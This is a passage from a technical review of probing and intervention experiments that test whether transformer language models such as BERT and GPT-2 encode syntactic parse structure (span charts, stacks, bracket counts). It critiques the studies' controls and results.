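Selectivity rises by 34.7 points from the initial vectors to layer 6. Better predictions on the real task account for 19.7 points, and worse predictions on the control task account for the other 15, probably because individual words become harder to identify as the layers mix in context. The two-layer probe predicted the real labels slightly better but was also better at memorising random ones, so it was less selective.

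### Correlations with span probabilities

Zhao and colleagues went on to test for the probabilities in a chart. They took the last layer's hidden states for the first and last words of a span and trained a probe to predict the span's marginal probability under its most probable label. They trained a separate probe for each span length and reported the correlation between its predictions and the values from the inside-outside algorithm. On treebank sentences, the results were:

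| Words in span | 12 layers, linear | 12 layers, two-layer probe | 1 layer, linear | 1 layer, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The two-layer probe, trained only on artificial text, did almost as well on treebank sentences, so it hadn't just fitted quirks of its training set. The initial word vectors gave much lower correlations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models approximately encode the marginals, and that training on masked words may push models towards the inside-outside algorithm.

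This is the most direct evidence so far for graded weights in a model's hidden states, but a probe could achieve a high correlation without them. Suppose ten spans have marginals of 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3 and six zeros. A probe that recovered only the most probable tree might output 1 for the first three spans and 0 for the rest. These outputs would correlate with the marginals at 0.96 despite carrying no information about uncertainty. A separate test on competing spans, such as "saw him" and "him with the binoculars", would avoid this problem, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

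The result is also harder to interpret because it depends on the probe. For ten-word spans, the linear probe's correlation is only 0.03 higher with 12 layers than with one. The difference is 0.09 with the larger probe, but that probe can do more of the computation itself.

### Learning to parse in stages

Parley studied how such a structure develops during training. The grammar comes from a family that Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) designed in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* so that they could calculate many of its properties in advance. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each symbol has two rules that produce a pair and 16 that produce a triple, and strings use pairs and triples equally often.

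No pair or triple has more than one possible parent, so the difficulty lies in finding where phrases begin and end. The rules produce a quarter of all possible pairs and a quarter of all possible triples, so in a true triple "a b c", "b c" has a one-in-four chance of also matching a rule. A chart parser would record this accidental phrase and reject it only when it failed to fit into a complete tree.

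Parley trained GPT-2-style models to predict the last symbol of a string and tested them on strings built entirely from triples. These have 27 symbols and make up only about one in 8,000 of the training strings. The loss fell in steps, and Parley could explain each one. If v is the number of symbols per level and f is the share of pairs and triples that the rules allow, the first two losses are approximately:

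Stage 1a: ln(vf) + (1 − f) · ln 2

Stage 1b: ln(vf)

In stage 1a, the model uses the last two visible symbols but doesn't distinguish strings that end in a pair from strings that end in a triple. With v = 8 and f = 1/4, on average two endings complete a triple and two complete a pair, with some overlap. In stage 1b, the model's predictions also reflect that the string ends in a triple, which leaves about two options.

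After that, each level of rules narrows down which phrase can come last, and therefore which symbol. If N endings are possible on average with the rules learned so far, the next level reduces this to

N′ = 1 + (v − 1)(m₃N − 1) / (v³ − 1)

where m₃ is the number of triples that each symbol can produce, here 16. The loss is about ln N′. For Parley's grammar, the formulas give:

| Stage | What the model has learned to use | Approximate loss | Equivalent number of equally likely endings |
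|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The last two visible symbols | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| 1b | The same, plus the fact that the ending is a triple | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 2 | The lowest two levels of rules | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 3 | All three levels | 0.26 | 1.3 |

Parley then used linear probes to check whether the model recognised the phrases that each stage requires. Each probe read the hidden state at the phrase's last symbol. The probes could first read the label of the phrase over symbols 22 to 24 in stage 1b, then the label of the phrase over symbols 19 to 21 in stage 2, and finally the label of the phrase over symbols 1 to 9 in stage 3.

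In the fully trained models, with six or 12 layers, probe accuracy for these labels had levelled off by the middle layer. Another probe predicted the last symbol of the string from the hidden state just before it. Its predictions kept improving through the second half of the network, and were best at a later layer in stage 3 than in stage 2. Early in training, when the model used only nearby symbols, they improved only in the first few layers.

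Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass, which builds up phrases, and the second half as the outside pass, which uses the wider context to refine the prediction. The pattern is consistent with this interpretation, but Parley did not probe for the inside or outside probabilities themselves.

This result is also consistent with the model keeping a stack. After symbol 26, a bottom-up parser would hold six items: the phrases over symbols 1–9, 10–18, 19–21 and 22–24, followed by symbols 25 and 26. These include all three phrases that Parley probed. A model that first updated a stack and then used it to predict the next symbol could produce the same division between the two halves of the network. Reading all six items from the state at symbol 26 would test for a stack more directly, because Parley probed for each phrase only where it ended.

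The phrase-label probes had another advantage because Parley trained and tested them on strings made entirely of triples. The phrases always ended in the same places, so the probes, unlike the language model, did not have to infer the boundaries.

### When every string has the same tree

To see how much of this came from having to find the tree, Parley also trained models only on strings made of triples. These strings all have the same tree shape, so the model never has to work out where phrases begin. The pattern was much simpler in a three-layer model, where the best possible prediction for stage 1 was readable after layer 1, for stage 2 after layer 2, and for stage 3 after layer 3.

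A three-layer model trained on varied trees never reached the lowest achievable loss, even with wider vectors and about 10 million training steps. Parley suspects it needs at least four layers. Using six layers made training better and more stable, and using 12 brought no further improvement. This comparison is useful because the test strings and the lowest achievable loss are almost the same. The extra layers seem to help the model find the tree or use it once found, though not necessarily with a chart.

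Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, also found an orderly progression with fixed trees. They trained four-layer masked models on strings of 16 symbols that always had the same binary tree. After layer *n*, their probe could identify the hidden symbols up to *n* levels above the string. They also showed how a transformer could compute the exact answer with one layer per tree level, by combining the upward and downward passes. A model therefore doesn't need a separate second half of its layers for the outside computation, at least when the tree is fixed.

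In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) found a similar order in autoregressive models. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary for predicting the next symbol. They also proved that a transformer can parse binary grammars with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with string length, and found that trained models closely resembled their construction. According to Parley, these experiments used a fixed tree as well.

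A model that filled in a chart one level of the tree at a time would work in local-to-global order. But when the tree is fixed, a model can learn which positions to combine without comparing alternative parses. These results show that transformers can build up a hierarchy layer by layer, but not how they select between competing phrases.

### Counting brackets

Most experiments that look for a parser's stack in trained models have used bracket strings. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari and colleagues trained one-layer models on Shuffle-k languages with one, two, four or six types of bracket, where brackets of different types may overlap. At each symbol, the model had to predict every bracket that could legally come next. The researchers then used probes to predict the number of open brackets of each type from the hidden state at the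 current symbol.

Even linear probes were highly accurate. Accuracy was higher with more bracket types, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to each count changing less often. With six types, a given count changes about once every six symbols. The strings had at most 50 symbols, so each count also stayed smaller when there were more types, which may have made it easier to guess.

They also ran the probe on a transformer that they had compiled from a short program instead of training. The program recognises balanced brackets, so they knew that the model kept track of the balance. The probe succeeded on this model too, which shows that the method can detect a count that is there. It doesn't show how often the method would find a count in a model that works differently. The control task doesn't show this either, because no probe could predict its random targets for new strings unless those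 targets depended on the input.

Tiwari and colleagues call what they found stack-like, since each count equals the depth of a stack that holds one type of bracket. If a language has only one type, the depth determines the whole stack because all of its items are identical, but with several types, the counts don't record the order in which the brackets opened. For example, "( [" and "[ (" both have one open bracket of each type. If brackets must nest properly, the next closing bracket must be "]" after the first string and ")" after the second. The languages that Tiwari and colleagues used allow either closing bracket in both cases, so a model doesn't need to track which bracket opened first.

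The missing information grows quickly. With six types of bracket, a stack of four items can take 1,296 forms but has only 126 possible sets of counts. Similarly, in English, a model that encodes a depth of four after "the dog near the" might not encode that the open phrases are S, NP, PP and NP, in that order. Decoding the depth wouldn't rule out that the model encodes a chart either, because the spans in the tree also determine the depth.

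### Phrases that are not in the tree

The experiments on known grammars have hardly tested for the competing phrases that a chart would also contain. Allen-Zhu and Li explicitly limit their probes to the phrases in the true tree, which they call the "backbone" of the dynamic programming table. A stack parser would also build these phrases. The table may also contain other phrases that are valid locally but don't fit the whole string.

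Parley's grammar contains many accidental phrases, but the probes tested only for the true ones. Parley and colleagues found that a complete string almost never has more than one tree when f is below about 3/8. Parley sets f to 1/4, so nearly all span marginals for complete strings should be close to 0 or 1, leaving few intermediate values for a probe to detect.

The models' outputs reflect graded weights. In stage 1a, Parley's models spread their predictions over endings that fit a pair and endings that fit a triple, in roughly the right proportions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues weakened the links between symbols so that a string no longer determined its hidden symbols, and their models' predictions still matched the exact probabilities, even though the training data gave only the correct answers. But a beam of stacks could produce the same outputs. Of the studies here, only Zhao and colleagues'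 compared hidden states with span probabilities.

Parley's setup would suit a stricter test. Raising f would make more strings truly ambiguous, and the inside-outside algorithm would supply the correct weights for the competing phrases. The test should use phrases from the higher levels, because a probe could easily memorise which pairs of visible symbols form a phrase. A second set of probes could try to read the six-item stack from the current symbol, using the same model and strings.

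### From artificial grammars to English

Some findings should carry over to natural language. Zhao and colleagues' probes worked on treebank sentences even without any training on real English. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried grammars in which each visible symbol stands for a class of words, with 300 words shared among three overlapping classes. The models learned these grammars too, and words from the same classes had similar initial vectors after training. A model can therefore learn a grammar even when it must also learn something like parts of speech.

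The match between tree levels and layers is less likely to carry over to English. In the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Parley, each level has its own symbols and every branch has the same number of levels. An English noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, and "barked" can be a complete verb phrase while the subject beside it has several levels of structure. English therefore has no fixed set of levels that a model could assign to successive layers. The artificial trees also have a fixed depth, which limits how large a stack can grow, so these experiments can't test sentences that need a larger one.

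English may also require less parsing. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, a GPT-2 model with only about 100,000 parameters can learn the English grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, whose strings average 28 words, because neighbouring parts of speech often reveal which phrase they belong to. Allen-Zhu and Li designed their own grammars to remove such clues. Even if a model has to combine phrases over hundreds of symbols to predict the next symbol in those grammars, it might use much simpler methods on ordinary sentences.

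The comparison between masked and autoregressive models may differ on English for the same reason. DeBERTa was worse than the GPT models at encoding the largest phrases, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it could fill in most masked symbols from about 20 symbols of context. That much context covers a small part of the tree for a 250-symbol string but most of a 25-word English sentence, so BERT may not have the same weakness.

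## Interventions that test whether the model uses the decoded structure

A probe can decode information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states or the attention while the model processes a sentence, then check whether its predictions change as the decoded structure implies. They have done this for parser actions, bracket depth and subject-verb links, but hardly at all for labelled spans.

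### Nudging, removing and cutting

A probe for parser actions can also serve as an editing tool. If it gives action a the probability P(a | h), the researcher repeatedly moves the hidden state h a small step in the direction that raises this probability fastest:

h ← h + ε · ∇P(a | h)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to h, and ε is the step size. The model then continues from the edited state. After "even though the band left the party", an edit towards the reading in which "the party" starts a new clause should make "went on" more likely. Any large enough edit will change the predictions somehow, so the researcher also needs to test continuations that the edit should not affect, and to try edits of the same size in random directions.

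Removal takes away the part of the hidden state that lies along a decoded direction w, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

If the model uses the decoded structure, it should make more mistakes when the directions that encode that structure are removed. The control is to remove the same number of random directions, since removing any part of the state may do some damage.

Cutting an attention link blocks information from moving between two words without directly editing the hidden states. Setting a head's score for an earlier word to minus infinity gives that word a weight of zero, and the head's other weights increase so that they still sum to one. The control is to cut a random link.

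A successful edit is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a failed edit may have missed a second copy of the information, or the model may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't find.

### Pushing GPT-2 towards another parse

Eisape and colleagues made gradient edits with each of their three action probes, one layer at a time. For every NP/Z prefix, they made one edit towards the object reading and one towards the new-clause reading. They trained separate probes for these edits, randomly setting 40% of the hidden state's components to zero, and found that these probes produced better edits. A probe trained this way can't depend on any single component, so following its gradient probably changes more of the places where GPT-2 stores the same information.

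Only the MLP probe's edits changed the predictions as expected, in both the small GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The effect was most significant at layer 2 of the small model, where edits towards the new-clause reading made continuations such as "went on" more likely. Eisape and colleagues describe the increase as about eightfold, or 3 nats, but these figures don't match. Three nats is a factor of e³, or about 20, while an eightfold increase is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats. Either the increase was about twentyfold or the unit is wrong.

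Eisape and colleagues also call the effects of their edits small in absolute terms. That is compatible with either figure, because a continuation whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 is 20 times as likely but still very unlikely.

The controls were a continuation that fits both readings ("that was raging") and one that fits neither (a full stop). The MLP probe's edits had "less interpretable effects" on these. "That was raging" is a poor control because an arc-standard parser has to choose GEN before it, so a nudge towards GEN should make both "that was raging" and "went on" more likely. Nudges in random directions would have been a cleaner comparison.

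The successful edits suggest that GPT-2 uses information about whether "party" attaches to "left", but not that it uses a stack, since the stack was part of the researchers' program. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the state at "party", the last word of the prefix, so the edit could affect the prediction directly, without any later step that works like a parser.

### Subject and object features in garden-path sentences

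In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller object that Eisape and colleagues' probe assumes a mechanism that a language model is unlikely to encode. They started from the model's predictions instead. After "after the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which "the bill" is the object, and "was" fits the reading in which it starts a new clause. They measured the preference as

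m = p(comma) − p("was")

and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that affected m most. Switching off every feature in turn would be slow, so they estimated the effect of a feature with activation a as

effect ≈ a · (average slope of m as the activation goes from 0 to a)

In Pythia-70m, 65 features passed their threshold for this type of sentence, and 155 did for sentences like "the guitarist knew the song". They labelled all of these features by hand and so identified the upper-layer features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

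To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller set the features by hand. For "signed the bill", they turned the end-of-clause features up at "signed". At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object and end-of-clause features off. The model then preferred "was" to the comma. After "the guitarist knew the song", the model had originally preferred "was", but the opposite changes to the subject and object features made it prefer a full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The edits also worked on a benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, although the features came from only 24 of each.

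Similar edits reversed the preference in the larger Gemma-2-2b, but a preference can reverse even when the newly preferred continuation remains unlikely. For the "guitarist" type, the probability of a full stop rose only from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. Hanna and Mueller point out that some third continuation had probably become more likely than both.

The identified features are also only part of the mechanism. A complete set should score 1, meaning that it reproduces the full model's preference when the other features are switched off. The identified sets scored 3.48 and 0.20 for the two sentence types in Pythia-70m, and 0.23 and 0.07 in Gemma-2-2b. Getting close to 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma-2-2b.

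The model seems to keep both readings active on ambiguous sentences. More than half of the features for each reading were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. This is evidence against the model keeping a single stack, but not against a beam of stacks or a prefix chart. It would help to know how active the features for the wrong reading are in unambiguous sentences. The action probe gave some probability to the wrong reading even after verbs that rule it out, such as "arrived" in place of "signed", so a little activity doesn't always mean that the model still represents that reading as possible.

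Hanna and Mueller then compared these features with the ones the action probe relies on. They used the same attribution method to find the features that affected the probe's choice between linking the verb to the noun and waiting. In each layer, they took as many of the probe's top features as there were features in the model's own set. In layers 3 and 4, these included 35% to 45% of the model's features, compared with almost none expected by chance. The overlap was highest, at 60% to 80%, in the initial word vectors, so part of the overlap comes from recognising the words.

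This is better evidence for the action probe than its parsing score is, because it shows that the probe relies partly on features that also drive the model's predictions. The evidence doesn't extend to the stack, since Hanna and Mueller gave the probe the verb and the noun directly.

Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on the task. After "the boy fed the chicken smiled", Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Its accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the sentence type. But the features it used to answer barely overlapped with those it used to predict the next word, and editing the subject and object features hardly changed the answers.

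### Two bracket experiments that seem to disagree

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed a depth direction from small transformers, and their accuracy collapsed. Sharma and colleagues removed depth and distance directions from similar models in the same year, and almost nothing happened. The models had different tasks:

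| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Types may overlap, as in "( [ ) ]" | Types must nest, as in "( [ ] )" |
| A closing bracket is allowed if | Its own type has an open bracket | It matches the last unclosed bracket |
| Information needed | One count per type | The type of one earlier bracket |
| Effect of removing depth | Accuracy on whole strings near zero | Almost none |

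Singh's models had one layer and predicted every bracket that could come next. Singh trained a linear probe for the depth of each bracket type, found the direction that the probe's weights responded to most strongly, and removed it from the final hidden states. Accuracy on whole strings fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

Accuracy per position fell much less than the whole-string score, which exaggerates the damage because one wrong position makes the whole string count as wrong. A model that got 90% of positions right, with independent errors, would get only about 0.5% of 50-symbol strings completely right.

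Singh made the edit just before the output step and did not rerun any of the transformer, so the experiment tests only what the output step uses. The final hidden state has to encode whether each count is zero, because that determines which closing brackets are allowed. A depth probe would naturally find a direction related to this. The result shows that the output depends on that direction, but not that the model keeps an ordered stack or even needs the exact counts.

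Singh takes the collapse as a sign that the model has no alternative encoding to compensate. But at this point in the network, no later layer could use one.

Sharma and colleagues scored their two-layer models mainly by accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening brackets. Getting one of these right requires information about the type of bracket to close, which can't be determined from depth.

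In the four models trained on harder versions of the task, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variation in depth, yet removing its direction did not lower accuracy. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed progressively more directions from their basic model and compared the losses with those from random directions:

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance probe | Accuracy lost, random |
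|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more damage throughout, probably because they overlapped more with the directions that encode bracket type. "Almost no effect" is accurate only for the first three rows. Removing 16 directions caused an average drop of 0.316, with very large variation.

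Cutting the attention link to the matching opening bracket was far more damaging, lowering accuracy by 0.967 on average in the four harder models, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link. The random link is a weak control, because nearly all the attention already went to the matching bracket. Still, the result shows that the models need this link to retrieve the bracket.

### Depth as an address

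Despite the removal results, the bracket models do use depth or distance to find the matching bracket. The second layer has to find this bracket before it can retrieve its type, and it does so by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys and recomputed the attention. The share going to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Keeping only those directions was also harmful, so the model needs other directions as well.

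They report no random-direction control for this test, and removing 32 of 64 dimensions would probably disrupt many computations. But the pattern is what one would expect from the two-layer bracket network of Yao and colleagues, which uses depth only to find the right opening bracket. Once it has that bracket's type, it can choose the closing bracket without the depth.

Where researchers remove a direction therefore matters as much as which direction they remove. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the final layer's output. If they also removed the directions there, as their description suggests, the model had already retrieved the bracket by that point. Both experiments would then show what the output step uses, which is a count in Singh's models and a bracket type in those of Sharma and colleagues.

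In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. To complete these correctly, the model must track how many more expressions are needed, as a parser's stack would. Between the two layers, they found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when exactly one more expression was needed. They set it to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value, but in the examples they show, the model still completed each string with the correct number of expressions.

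Intervening on a feature for adjectives in a small English-like grammar also failed to steer the model. The model presumably kept a count, since more than 99% of the strings it generated were valid. The feature may have been a by-product of the count or one of several copies of it, so this result doesn't show that the model works without a count.

### Cutting links in a pretrained model

Sharma and colleagues also trained two-layer models with only one attention head per layer, which limits how information can move between words. The training sentences were artificial, and the verb had to agree with its subject across up to three prepositional phrases. Cutting the second layer's attention link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy from 99% to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model used the verb-to-subject link in both layers, and accuracy collapsed only when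 both links were cut.

Pretrained models are more robust. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied the four attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that most consistently link verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentences such as "the woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window". If P is the probability of "amused" when the choice is between those two words, their measure of subject preference is

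σ = (P in the full sentence − P after "the window is") / (P after "the woman is" − P after "the window is")

A value of 1 means that GPT-2 behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 as if the window were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

Timkey and Linzen compared the effect of the subject heads with that of forcing four randomly chosen heads to attend to one noun or the other. The effect of the subject heads was not significantly larger by the word-pair measure. The difference was narrowly significant by a second measure, which covered the whole next-word distribution.

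GPT-2 may have the same information elsewhere. Its smallest version has 144 heads, so the other 140 could still carry information about "woman" to the verb. The representations of words such as "by" and "window" may also already contain some of it. Timkey and Linzen also suggest that the four heads may have mattered more early in training and are left over from that stage. Either way, the near-total loss from cutting one link in a bracket model poorly predicts what happens in GPT-2.

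### Edits to spans and phrase labels

The evidence on the chart side is much thinner. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about whether a word begins or ends a phrase from BERT's final layer. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the more common answer. They then measured how often BERT correctly predicted a hidden word:

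| | Phrase start | Phrase end |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Always guessing the common answer | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| Word prediction, no edit | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Word prediction, boundary removed | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| Word prediction, random directions removed | 57.5 | 57.3 |

Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's representations lowered word-prediction accuracy by about one percentage point, although a probe could decode the boundaries well. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it from 57.0% to 33.3%. The choice of layer also matters, because BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and rely on them little at the end. Elazar and colleagues found larger effects when they removed the boundaries from layers 5 to 7, though the drop for phrase starts was still small.

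Their removal method has since turned out to be imprecise. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used it to remove dependency labels and found that removing the same number of random directions did more damage. They then tried a method that removes one direction per label, from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. When the words were left unmasked, this lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing random directions left it at 94.0%.

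BERT thus appears to use information about dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable and they expected no clear effect. The imprecision matters less for boundaries because the original method removed far fewer directions there and the random control did little harm.

The closest experiment to a span edit is in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021). In "the skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". The researchers masked "is" and edited BERT's state at that position to encode being inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries, the edit should make it more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

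They found eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. With each direction w pointing towards "inside", the edited state is

h⁺ = h₀ + 4 · Σ |w · h| w

where h₀ is what remains of the state after removing all eight. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a state that encodes being outside. The "inside" edit raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points in BERT-base, most at layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but BERT rarely made mistakes to begin with. In sentences where it had originally preferred the wrong form, the reduction reached 16 points.

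The controls support the result. Edits along random directions produced no consistent pattern, and the clause edits made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well. Probes at every layer could detect whether a word was inside the clause, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect.

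This is good evidence that BERT uses a clause boundary, but it doesn't favour a chart over a stack. The edit changes whether one word belongs to a relative clause, without setting where the clause begins or ends. A stack parser would also need to track whether the clause was still open when it reached the verb.

Two more recent studies come close to testing whether the model uses the decoded structure. Chen and Chin swapped the state of the main verb and measured the effect on later hidden states, but explicitly left open whether the model's behaviour depends on it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes edits that replace the subject or object in a model's encoding of a sentence, which changes the word in a grammatical role but not the phrase structure.

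No published study appears to have edited the label or end points of a particular span and measured the effect on a model's predictions. Nor does any appear to have changed the weight of a competing span that is absent from the final tree. Researchers have therefore tested far more directly whether models use attachments, depth and the top of a stack than whether they use chart entries. This difference in testing is not evidence that models don't use a chart.

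A masked model trained on a known grammar, such as one of Zhao and colleagues' models, would allow a comparable test. The inside-outside algorithm can compute the probabilities for a masked word first over all possible parses, then over only the parses without a given span. Researchers could choose spans for which the two sets of probabilities differ clearly, then edit the hidden states until a probe no longer detects the span. If the model uses the span's chart entry, its predictions should move from the first set towards the second. Removing an unrelated span of the same length, or the same number of random directions, should not have this effect.
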